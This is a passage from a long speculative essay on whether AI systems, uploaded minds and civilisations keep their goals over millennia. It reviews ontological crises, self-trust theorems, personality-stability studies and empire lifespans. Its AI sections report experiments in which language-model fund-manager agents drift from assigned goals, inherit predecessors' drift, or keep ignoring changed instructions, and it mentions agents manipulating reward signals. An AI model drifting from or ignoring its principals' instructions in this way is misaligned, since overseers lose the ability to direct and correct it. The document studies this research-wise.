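Omohundro expects competition to push agents towards consistency, because others can exploit the inconsistent ones. Bostrom thinks this pressure has limits, since an agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit it loses little by staying slightly inconsistent. A forecaster should therefore expect agents to become consistent at uneven rates. An isolated crew might keep its inconsistencies for centuries, then resolve them quickly when it meets a trading partner that could exploit them.

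The proof about realistic agents does not remove this difficulty, because it concerns deliberate rewriting. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent's policy is a fixed rule that assigns an action to every possible history, including everything the agent could ever learn. A standard learning program therefore follows a single policy even as its behaviour changes with experience. A system whose conduct slowly shifted through ordinary learning would never have "modified itself" in their sense, and the theorem would not rule out the shift if the original policy was not optimal.

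That is the more likely danger for AI systems built from neural networks, in which training adjusts the weights, the numbers that produce both the system's knowledge and its choices. Bostrom notes that for an agent to have a motivation, the motivation may need to be integrated with how the agent makes decisions. A perfectly preserved goal file would be useless if learning gradually changed how the rest of the system interpreted the file or how much the file affected its decisions.

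### When the concepts behind a goal disappear

An agent that keeps its goal in a separate file still needs concepts to state the goal, and learning may replace those concepts. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis, where an "ontology" is an agent's model of what exists. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

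De Blanc suggests translating each situation in the new model back into the old one and scoring it there. A program finds the translation by searching for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that make the two models agree as closely as possible on what the agent would see and what would happen if it acted. The program measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

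De Blanc tried the method on a very simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for a translation ten times from random starting points. The best one it found matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divides the new middle place about equally between the two middle places of the old corridor.

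The table gives the translated scores for de Blanc's goal and for one he does not discuss, which is to stand in the third place from the left.

| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old one | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

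The original goal is unchanged, but the other goal moves, and the agent now prefers the fourth place from the left. In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also the second from the right, and the translation preserves the distance from the right. If the designers had meant "two steps from the left-hand door", the agent would now be standing in the wrong place. It could not detect the mistake from its old goal, because the old description fitted both meanings equally well until the corridor turned out to be longer.

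The program also found several translations that no small adjustment would improve, and De Blanc kept the best. Two distant colonies that made the same discovery might search less thoroughly and could settle on different translations of the founders' goal, without either making an obvious mistake.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's senses and means of acting stay the same, which would hardly be true of a crew that rebuilt itself several times during a voyage. He hoped that programmers could translate a goal into many possible models before switching the agent on. To cover discoveries made thousands of years later, they would have to anticipate at least the general form of the new science.

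One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this because the signal only stands in for what designers care about, and the agent might manipulate it. Vague instructions have the same weakness as his second corridor goal. "Protect human beings" is clear while every human has one body. A crew of uploads would have to decide whether a paused copy, or a mind merged from two copies, counts as one human, two or none.

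Nobody knows how often such crises would occur. Goals about ordinary objects have survived great changes in physics. For example, people still wanted warm houses after they learned that heat is molecular motion. The goals most at risk are probably those that depend on disputed ideas, such as personhood, consciousness or legitimate authority. Many instructions that a home government would care about depend on such ideas.

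### Trusting a successor

A long-lived AI system would rewrite itself or build successors many times, and would have to decide whether to trust each new version. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A theorem of mathematical logic poses an obstacle to the most straightforward way of modelling such agents.

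Suppose that agent A acts only if it can prove, from a certain set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build agent B, which uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. B will face situations that A cannot foresee, so A cannot check B's actions one at a time. It needs a general argument:

1. B will do something only if B has proved that it is safe.
2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
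3. Therefore whatever B does will be safe.

A cannot prove the second step. According to Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. A therefore cannot approve a successor that uses exactly the same reasoning as A.

A can avoid the theorem by using a stronger set of axioms that includes the assumption that B's axioms are reliable. But any successor to B must then have even weaker axioms. An agent that expected to rewrite itself 1,000 times would have to start with 1,000 layers of axioms, and the last version could not approve a successor at all.

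The obstacle applies to agents that demand proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and gives first sketches of theorems for such agents. The paper defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not want to modify the second when given the chance.

Their results concern updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. A puzzle shows how this differs from ordinary decision-making. A being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, your expected gain from being willing to pay is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only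 loses you $10, so under most decision theories you should refuse. Before the toss, an agent that followed one of those theories would therefore want to change how it makes decisions, even though it would still want money just as much afterwards.

The argument about goals does not rule out a change in how a crew makes decisions. A crew could keep all its original goals and still adopt a new way of deciding, such as always retaliating against a broken agreement, whatever the consequences. Its values would be the same, but the home government would find it far more dangerous to cross.

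An updateless agent, which chooses its whole policy at once, would pay in this puzzle without needing to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that results depend only on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. Their result therefore doesn't cover some of the cases in which Bostrom expects goals to change. For example, if a treaty partner can read the agent's code and rewards it for having certain goals, how the agent thinks affects the outcome.

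Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying, because no realistic agent could settle all its future choices in one enormous calculation. For an agent that makes its choices one by one, they must also assume that it coordinates well with itself. In their example of how this can fail, an agent has to choose twice between a green and a red button, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. But if the agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it chooses red the other time, it expects to earn more by choosing red this time too. To rule this out, Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

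An AI-run civilisation would probably accept successors on strong evidence that their goals were unchanged, as people do when they appoint a judge. Each new version would still carry a small chance of an undetected change, and the risk would add up over many versions. The theory explains why a system would try to keep that chance low, but only tests can show how low it is.

### Experiments with a simulated fund manager

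Experimenters have started with language models, AI systems that read and write text. A model given tools and a task can act as an agent for long stretches without supervision. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) looked for goal drift, a tendency to depart from an assigned goal over time. They observed only behaviour and made no claims about the models' internal goals.

In their simulation, the agent manages investments for a fictional company, Apex Capital. It has standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and no investment serves both aims. The simulation lasts 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year. The agent receives news about successful competitors, complaints from staff and investors, and irrelevant technical questions. If it starts to depart from its goal, it also receives favourable news about its new strategy.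 None of these messages is a direct order to change its goal.

The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that goes to the right companies. If an agent invests 80% of its budget correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, running each test with 20 different random selections of messages.

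When the instructions simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The direction was predictable in both cases, since the agents moved towards whatever the messages favoured. The models drifted less from low emissions than from profit, so they may also have had a bias towards low emissions. Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", and the more capable models improved most. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting.

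Arike and colleagues also told agents to pursue one goal temporarily as a means to another. An agent running a fund, for instance, might have to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions. The worry is that an agent will come to treat the means as its real purpose. The longer an agent had pursued the temporary goal, the more it tended to stick with it afterwards. Further tests suggested that this is partly because models become more inclined to continue patterns in the record of their own actions as that record grows.

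On a long voyage, a crew of AI systems might spend centuries gathering energy and materials to build a friendly settlement later. If such systems tend to repeat what they have been doing, the home government could predict that they will keep gathering. This prediction would be based on habit and would not require the competition that Hanson expects to favour growth.

### Drift that passes from one agent to another

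Newer models did much better on the basic test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated it with eight models and model variants, using more explicit instructions and ten random selections of messages. Only GPT-4o mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations over 30 steps.

They then had the newer models take over the fund after GPT-4o mini had run it for 30 steps and drifted away from profit. Each new model received the full record, with the original instructions still at the top, and managed the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted all the pressure on their own, but after taking over they generally moved further from the goal. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently, and most models varied considerably between runs.

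A harder version combined the takeover with a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions for 32 steps, as instructed, and should then have switched to profit. It continued for ten more steps before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the investments within ten steps. Most of the others correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the low-emission shares the fund already held. Menon and colleagues count this as a form of drift, because the instructions required the agent to use the whole budget. It looks to me more like a failure of competence, since these agents identified the right goal but only partly carried it out.

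In another test, the same model worked towards profit for 15 steps before the experimenters changed its standing instructions, unannounced, to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these two had failed to detect the change or had detected it but still followed the earlier record. For a home government, the results suggest a risk that an agent may abandon its orders because of what it reads, or ignore new orders because of what it has already done.

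Almost every run in that test followed one goal or the other completely. Which goal a given run will follow is uncertain, but the behaviour looks more like one of two patterns than a random walk. However, the simulation included only two goals, so it could not have revealed a slow drift towards a goal nobody had thought of.

Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did poorly at correcting the fund until the experimenters stated explicitly that the budget included shares it already owned, and then it corrected the fund consistently. For most other models, the clearer wording made little or no difference.

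A short test of obedience poorly predicted how an agent would behave over a longer run. Menon and colleagues gave each model a profit goal in its standing instructions, then immediately sent a user message telling it to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the standing instructions in every run. Qwen3-235B was next best, but it drifted readily in several of the longer tests. Some models that resisted drift better in those tests nearly always obeyed the user in the short one. Someone who used a test like this to choose AI systems for a voyage could easily pick the wrong ones.

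The experimenters also tried an imaginary emergency room, where the agent was instructed to put insured patients first. The pressure in this setting was to treat the sickest first, as critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. The effect of an earlier agent's record depended heavily on the setting, so results from the trading simulation may not carry over to other kinds of work. An agent that keeps to its goal is also not necessarily behaving well, and many people would trust an agent more if it drifted from its goal in this case.

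Other long tests measure competence more than whether an agent keeps its original goals. Menon and colleagues cite Backlund and Petersson (2025), who found large differences between models when agents pursued a complex goal over a long period. An agent that loses track of its task may fail as badly as one with new goals, but it is less likely to pursue some other goal skilfully, so it is probably less dangerous to its neighbours.

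### From a few hours to a thousand years

The 100,000 tokens in the study by Arike and colleagues are roughly 75,000 English words, which a person could read in about five hours. A thousand years is about 1.75 million times as long. Even a week-long run would cover only about 1/52,000 of that time.

The tests look longer when measured in simulated time. Each run of 30 quarters covers seven and a half years, so ten runs cover 75. If the drift rate were constant, 75 years without drift would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 4% a year. For values to have an even chance of staying unchanged for 1,000 years, the rate would have to be about 0.07% a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was no higher than that would take about 4,300 simulated years without drift, or about 580 runs.

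A well-funded laboratory could easily do 580 runs, but each would cover only the first seven and a half years. Arike and colleagues found that agents became more inclined to repeat themselves as their records grew, which suggests that the rate of drift is not constant. To learn about year 900, experimenters would need either very long runs or a good theory of how drift builds up.

The takeover tests are also a reason to measure how often an agent that has gone wrong recovers. Suppose a civilisation hands power from one AI system to the next, and each sound system has a 1% chance of being followed by one that has drifted. The long-run outcome then depends on how often a drifted system is followed by a sound one.

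| Chance of recovery at each handover | Long-run share of systems that are sound |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

If systems never recover from drift, practically every line has drifted after 1,000 handovers, but with even modest recovery, most lines are sound at any given time, indefinitely, though each still drifts now and then. Over millennia, whether a model recovers consistently, as GPT-5.1 did, or adopts its predecessor's habits could therefore matter more than a small difference in how often it drifts unprompted. A home government would still face the risk that a ship's system is in one of its bad periods when it meets the crew.

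Recovery in these experiments was possible because the model could still read its original instructions word for word. Its weights were also frozen, so only the context, the text it had read and written so far, changed during a run. Deleting that text and starting again would undo the drift completely. The result also matters for institutions that would start a fresh copy to judge a dispute, because a fresh model may become corrupted by reading a corrupted record.

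A system that learned continually could not keep a thousand years of events in its context, so it would have to summarise them, store them elsewhere or train on them. Training changes the weights, and therefore how the system interprets its instructions. It might still have the instruction "maximise profits" in its context but have learned to interpret it differently. Neither Arike and colleagues nor Menon and colleagues tested learning that changes the weights. Uploads would be closer to this kind of system than today's language models are, because a brain has no separate store of fixed weights.

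## What long human lives suggest about uploaded people

An upload would begin as a copy of a human being, so records of how people change are the closest available evidence about how uploads would change. Psychologists have followed some people for more than 60 years, but they have mostly measured personality traits, which are lasting patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour such as sociability or conscientiousness. Traits are different from values. A conscientious officer carries out her duties carefully whether she thinks she owes them to the home government or to the colony. The studies are therefore better evidence about a crew member's future personality than about her future values.

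### Keeping one's rank and staying the same

When psychologists call a trait stable, they often mean that people keep their places relative to one another. They measure this by correlating people's scores at two different times. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same relative position, and about 0 if the early scores don't help predict the later ones. Even when the correlation is high, the average level of the trait can change, because a whole group can change together.

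Suppose five crew members score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for caution when they leave, and 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 a century later. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, yet the least cautious member is now as cautious as the second most cautious used to be. If the scores had instead become 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average would not have changed, but the least and most cautious members would have swapped places. A home government that picks the most cautious applicants is relying on their ranking to stay the same, while people on a later ship that meets the crew need to know how cautious the crew is by then.

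### The longest studies

In about 1950, teachers rated 1,208 Scottish children, aged around 14, on six characteristics such as perseverance and stability of moods. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced the survivors, and 174 of them agreed to rate themselves on the same characteristics. Each also asked someone who knew them well to rate them. None of the characteristics showed a significant positive correlation over the 63 years. A more complex model, which allowed for differences between the groups of raters, found that stability of moods persisted to some degree (0.26), and perhaps conscientiousness did too (0.22), but the model needed strong assumptions.

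The study could easily have missed a modest link between personality at 14 and at 77, so its result doesn't show that nothing of a 14-year-old's personality survives. At 77, people's ratings of themselves correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with the ratings by someone close to them. If teachers and pupils would have agreed about equally well, say at 0.37, a true correlation of 0.3 across the 63 years would show up as about 0.11. The study couldn't reliably distinguish that from zero, because with so few people the margin of error is about 0.15 either way.

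Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* by having people describe themselves at both ages. The 1,795 American participants answered questions about ten traits in high school in 1960 and again 50 years later. The average correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error.

If the trait follows the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means that the more sociable of two randomly chosen classmates at 16 has about a 60% chance of still being the more sociable at 66, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This would discourage a home government hoping for predictability. A person in the top 1% for some trait is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above average. Fifty years later, she would be expected to score only about 0.8 standard deviations above the average of her peers, with roughly a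 one in five chance of being below it.

Average trait levels also shifted over the 50 years, by 0.63 of a standard deviation on a typical trait. The shift was mostly towards what psychologists call maturity, with people becoming calmer, tidier and more considerate. Damian and colleagues warn that gaps in the 1960 records may have exaggerated it. Individuals also differed in how they changed. According to Damian's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 42% of people became more emotionally stable, 55% stayed about the same and 3% became less stable.

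Damian and colleagues also compared each person's whole pattern of high and low traits at 16 and 66, and found an average correlation of 0.37. Once they removed the pattern that most people share, the figure fell to 0.17. Much of the similarity across 50 years therefore came from that shared pattern, and people were closer to it at 66 than at 16. Someone predicting an old crew member's character might do nearly as well by studying old people in general as by studying her youth.

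Most uploads would probably be scanned as adults, and adults change more slowly than teenagers. Harris and colleagues summarise several earlier studies that show how much the starting age matters.

| People followed | Interval | Correlations for different traits |
|---|---|---|
| 799 Hawaiians, from primary school | about 40 years | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Harvard graduates, from about age 22 | about 45 years | 0.19 to 0.38 |
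| 99 men, from middle age | 30 years | 0.28 to 0.74 |
| Damian and colleagues: 1,795 Americans, from age 16 | 50 years | 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Harris and colleagues: 174 Scots, from age 14 | 63 years | −0.14 to 0.12 |

The intervals and methods differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but reviews that hold the interval fixed show the same pattern. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 152 studies and found that the correlation over about seven years rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A larger review of newer studies, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), covered 178,503 people and also found that stability rose in early life, but it increased little after age 25. Researchers disagree about whether stability falls again in old age. *The Development of the Rank-Order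 Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) notes that several studies have found such a fall, while a recent one with better methods did not. If the fall is real and comes from failing bodies and brains, uploads might avoid it.

### What people believe about their own stability

Crew members could tell the home government that they will not change. They would probably mean it, but people tend to think of personality as more fixed than it is. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated the five main personality traits among the most stable, and thought they changed much less than income, health or life satisfaction.

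Wright and colleagues then measured the actual changes in eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Extraversion fell by 0.78 of a standard deviation between the ages of 15 and 90, more than most of the other characteristics changed in either direction. Conscientiousness rose by only 0.48 overall, but it rose and fell along the way, and those changes added up to 1.91, more than for self-esteem, loneliness or life satisfaction.

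The respondents were judging people in general, and someone may know things about herself that make her own forecast more accurate. Across all the characteristics, their ratings broadly followed the real differences. But a crew member who believes that personality hardly changes has little reason to look for signs of change in herself or to ask for safeguards before she leaves.

The same surveys also asked how important religion was to people, which is closer to a value than a trait is. Its average importance changed less over the lifespan than any of the other 31 measures on a continuous scale. But an average can stay still while individuals move in opposite directions, so this is only tentative evidence that deep commitments last better than traits. If one crew member loses her faith for every one who finds it, the average will not change, but the home government will have lost some of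 the believers it chose.

### From one lifetime to a thousand years

Suppose a study of adults found a correlation of 0.6 between personality scores taken 50 years apart. If the correlation keeps shrinking at the same rate, it falls to 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, after a century. After 1,000 years it is 0.6^20, which is practically zero. But some part of a personality might never change. The correlation could then fall quickly at first and level off at, say, 0.4. These two possibilities look almost the same over the periods that anyone has been able to study.

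| Years | Steady decay | Levelling off at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.40 |

In the first 50 years, the two columns never differ by more than about 0.03, which is too small a difference for psychologists to measure. For a trait their questionnaire called mature personality, Damian and colleagues got a corrected correlation of 0.43 with one estimate of the measurement error and 0.31 with another. But after the crew's 142 subjective years of travel, the correlation would be 0.23 on the first column's assumption and 0.43 on the second's.

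Comparing short and long studies does not settle the matter either. The correlation of 0.74 over 6.7 years that Roberts and DelVecchio report for late middle age would shrink to about 0.11 after 50 years of steady decay. Damian and colleagues found 0.23, even though they started with teenagers, so the correlation seems to have levelled off. But questionnaire errors lower a correlation by the same proportion however long the interval. If the questionnaires are 80% reliable, the true correlation over 6.7 years is about 0.93, and steady decay would leave 0.56 after 50 years. That is well above the corrected 0.31, so the sign of levelling off disappears, and the lower figure could be due to people changing more in their youth.

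Researchers who do expect a floor disagree about its height. Damian and colleagues report that Fraley and Roberts's (2005) model put it at about 0.20 for people first measured in adolescence, using studies that lasted 30 years at most. Replication Index (2019), a blog on the reliability of psychological research, describes a model in which about 70% of the reliable differences between people are lasting. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only the first includes measurement error, but they would imply very different prospects for an upload. Fraley and Roberts also argue that the size of such a correlation reveals little about the processes that keep people stable or change them.

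For uploads, the causes of stable personality matter more than the correlation. Damian and colleagues suggest that traits may persist partly because people keep the same genes and partly because they seek out similar roles and surroundings. An upload would have no living cells for its genes to act in, so their influence would last only as far as the software reproduced it, and someone could alter the software. Surroundings could also change far more than they do for any human, for instance when a crew that has spent 142 years in one small society arrives at an empty planetary system. Even if human personality always keeps some minimum stability, the causes of that stability might not survive uploading.

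Trends in average traits are also hard to extrapolate. If extraversion kept falling as fast as it does between ages 15 and 90, a person would be more than 10 standard deviations less extraverted after 1,000 years, far outside anything psychologists have seen. The trend must eventually slow or stop, but no human has lived long enough to show when. Illness and the deaths of friends may also cause some of the decline, and uploads could avoid both.

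### Old uploads and young copies

If Hanson is right that minds become less adaptable with subjective age, even perfect hardware would not keep an upload flexible for ever.

Personality studies only weakly support this idea. Traits become more stable up to early adulthood, but the 2022 review found little increase in stability after that, so people do not seem to grow steadily more rigid over the decades. Traits are also a poor test of Hanson's claim, which is mainly about the ability to learn new skills. An old engineer who cannot learn to work with a new kind of machine might still change her mind about whom she serves.

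In *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of uploads, Hanson expects the vast majority of working uploads to be near the subjective age at which they are most productive, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. That age depends on the job. Research on novelists cited in the book found that those who work by experiment do their best work at about 38 to 50, and those who start from a clear concept at about 29 to 40. An employer could save a copy of a worker just before her best years, run it until those years were over, and then start again from the same file.

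This would limit how far a workforce could drift. Suppose each copy starts from a file saved at age 40 and works for 50 subjective years. If a copy's values have a 1% chance of changing each year, there is a 39% chance that they will change by the end of its career. A change would be almost certain in one mind run for 1,000 years at that rate. Twenty copies run one after another would cover the same period, but each would start with the same values.

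The twentieth copy also starts with no knowledge of the previous 950 years and, like a stored judge, would depend on whoever briefed her. Hanson's workers would face this problem less often than a ship's crew, because a fast upload economy could go through many subjective careers in a few calendar years. On a long voyage, a home government would have to choose between an old captain who remembers everything but can no longer adapt and a young one who can adapt but has missed most of the journey. Running the crew in shifts could avoid part of this choice. If a tenth of them were awake at any time, each would live through only about 14 of the 142 years.

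Slate Star Codex describes an arrangement in which one upload spends every day on holiday and is copied 1,000 times each morning. The copies work for 24 hours and are then deleted, so 99.9% of the minds are at work at any moment, and all of them remember a life of leisure. The original's holidays can change her values, but the copies' work can't, because she never receives their memories. Any change in her is passed on to all 1,000 copies the next morning.

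Large numbers of copies would also make individuals easier to predict. Slate Star Codex gives its own example, in which a copy of one celebrity is attracted to a copy of another and looks up how often such copies have accepted an invitation before, finding that they did so 87.35% of the time. A home government could likewise learn a great deal about a crew member by putting thousands of her copies in situations she might meet. The method works best for copies that separated recently and situations many of them have already faced. It would be much less reliable for a crew member who had lived apart from her other copies for a century and then met something new.

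Some old uploads would retire instead of being deleted. An upload who costs $100 a year to run at human speed costs 10 cents a year at a thousandth of that speed, and Slate Star Codex points out that $10 invested at 1% would pay for this indefinitely. The retired upload would experience about a week every 20 years. She would therefore keep the values of her working life for a very long time by the calendar, and people who wanted to know what the founders had intended could wake her and ask. But she would depend on the faster minds around her to protect the computer and the investment. Slate Star Codex expects a war would probably destroy her data centre within a few minutes of her own time.

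All this depends on how a society that does not exist would treat its workers. Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% allowing for the chance that they do not. He cites a list of 28 predictions that John Watkins published in 1900 as one success of long-range forecasting, but Slate Star Codex judged only eight of them even partly correct. Hanson's general point about age needs fewer assumptions than his picture of daily life among uploads, because anyone who can choose between an old copy and a young one will have some reason to prefer the young one for jobs that require new skills.

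### Editing one's own values

An upload might be able to edit her own values instead of waiting for experience to change her. She would then have the same reason to protect her values that Omohundro gives for AI systems, and she might also fear that a cleverer mind would manipulate her. Some people therefore expect values to become much more stable once editing is possible. If they are right, a forecaster who knew what an upload wanted when the editing tools became available would know what she wanted ten thousand years later.

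The same tools would make it easier to abandon a value. People already try to change themselves, and Wright and colleagues mention promising early evidence that targeted programmes can alter personality traits. Most early edits would probably be similarly modest. An upload who found her anxiety unpleasant might reduce it and then care less about dangers to the people at home. Another might notice that her loyalty to a distant government brought her only regret. If she cared more about being happy than being loyal, removing the loyalty would serve her present values.

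A forecaster needs to know which kind of edit will come first. Suppose that each year an upload has a 0.1% chance of making her current values permanent and a 0.1% chance of editing away the value the forecast depends on. After 1,000 years, there is a 43% chance that she made her original values permanent, a 43% chance that she edited away that value first, and a 14% chance that she has done neither. If she were ten times less likely to edit away that value each year, the chances would be about 61%, 6% and 33%. Nobody has any data to estimate either rate.

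People who wanted to fix their values would also have to choose when to do it. The Americans whom Damian and colleagues studied became more responsible and considerate between the ages of 16 and 66. If they had been able to fix their characters at 16, many would have missed these changes. At 66 they might be glad that they could not, but the changes themselves would have shaped that judgement. Similarly, a 66-year-old about to fix her character could not know how she would judge that choice at 500 if she kept changing.

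Fixed values could become a burden. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an endless life would have to become tedious. Some purposes can be completed, so a crew member who lives to found a settlement might see it finished after 200 years. She would then have to find another purpose, and her original values may do little to determine which one. Pleasures such as food, music and company can be repeated for as long as she enjoys them. A forecaster could be more confident about an upload who lives mainly for these pleasures than about one who lives for great projects. But people who volunteer to settle other stars are likely to care more about the projects.

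An upload could also allow herself to change within limits. She might save a copy of herself before departure and give it a veto over large edits, so that she could adopt new interests and correct her mistakes but could not give up her promises without the copy's consent. Outsiders could not predict exactly what she would want, but they would know roughly how far she could change. The arrangement would fail if she changed through many edits that were each too small to need consent. It would also give authority over her to a copy that knew nothing of the last 500 years, which she had lived through. She might reasonably regard that copy as a stranger and look for a way to delete it.

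## What old institutions and separated peoples suggest about civilisations

A few states and companies have lasted 1,000 years. Their histories are the closest evidence on how long a society might keep the same goals. But historians know much more about when states ended than about whether each generation still wanted what the founders wanted.

### How long empires last

If a state's yearly risk of ending doesn't change with age, its chance of survival follows the same formula as a constant drift rate. Statisticians call this memoryless, because a state that has lasted 500 years has the same expected remaining lifetime as a new one. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found this pattern among 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, with an average lifetime of about 220 years.

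Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years, counting any power that ruled at least one subordinate territory. They lasted 298 years on average, or a risk of ending of about 0.34% a year. In a memoryless process, where that risk does not change with age, the standard deviation of the lifetimes equals their average, and the median is 69% of the average. The empires' lifetimes had a standard deviation of 310 years and a median of 210, close to the predicted 298 and 207. A statistical test showed no significant departure from the pattern, though Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the pattern holds.

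At that rate, an empire has about a 3.5% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The crew's home government would have about a 1 in 850 chance of lasting the 2,010 years needed to receive the first message from the star. Even a perfectly loyal crew would probably report to a government that did not exist when the crew left.

By contrast, a team led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer studied 324 pre-modern states and found that their risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database, covering 291 societies, gave a similar result. Humans' risk of dying, however, keeps doubling for as long as they live.

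The table compares three patterns. The first uses Ciliberti's average, and the rates in the other two are illustrative.

| Years since founding | Constant risk of 0.34% a year | Risk rises from 0.1% to 0.5% over 200 years, then stays level | Risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| 200 | 51% | 55% | 65% |
| 500 | 19% | 12% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 1% | practically nil |

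The first two columns differ by only a few percentage points after 200 years, so a sample of 168 empires could easily be too small to tell them apart. The two teams also began counting an empire's age at different points. Ciliberti's empires had on average already reached about two thirds of their maximum size when they entered his database, so some may have passed the years when they were least likely to end. End dates are debatable too. The Byzantine Empire could be said to have ended in 1204, when Crusaders partitioned Constantinople, or in 1453, when the Turks took it. Scheffer's team used a range of dates for such cases, and counted as an ending anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government, written records and much of the population.

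Neither result shows how risk changes for a single state. Suppose half of all states face a constant risk of 1% a year and the other half a constant 0.1%. The average risk at the start is 0.55%. After 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.23%, although no state has become any safer. This sorting could hide ageing in individual states, and it could also produce the levelling off that Scheffer's team found. For the same reason, a civilisation that has lasted 5,000 years is more likely than a young one to be durable, even if lasting did nothing to strengthen it.

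Whether any of this carries over to an AI-run civilisation depends on why those societies ended. Ciliberti suggests that the risk stays constant because empires compete with neighbours who also keep adapting. He thinks large empires usually fall to rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. An institution without rivals would escape much of that. Scheffer's team puts more weight on internal causes, including environmental damage and growing inequality. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, thinks droughts and other disasters often trigger collapse only if a society is already weak. An isolated colony would take internal problems like these with it.

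The two accounts also suggest different warning signs. In Ciliberti's data, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably before they ended, over the last fifth of their lives. A civilisation's size would therefore often give an outsider no warning. Recovery time after a crisis may be a better guide. Resilience describes the Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States, who went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time.

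### Companies

There are far more companies to study than empires, though over much shorter periods. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analysed over 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A company counted as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. The risk of death hardly depended on a company's age, and about half the companies died within ten years, whatever their line of business.

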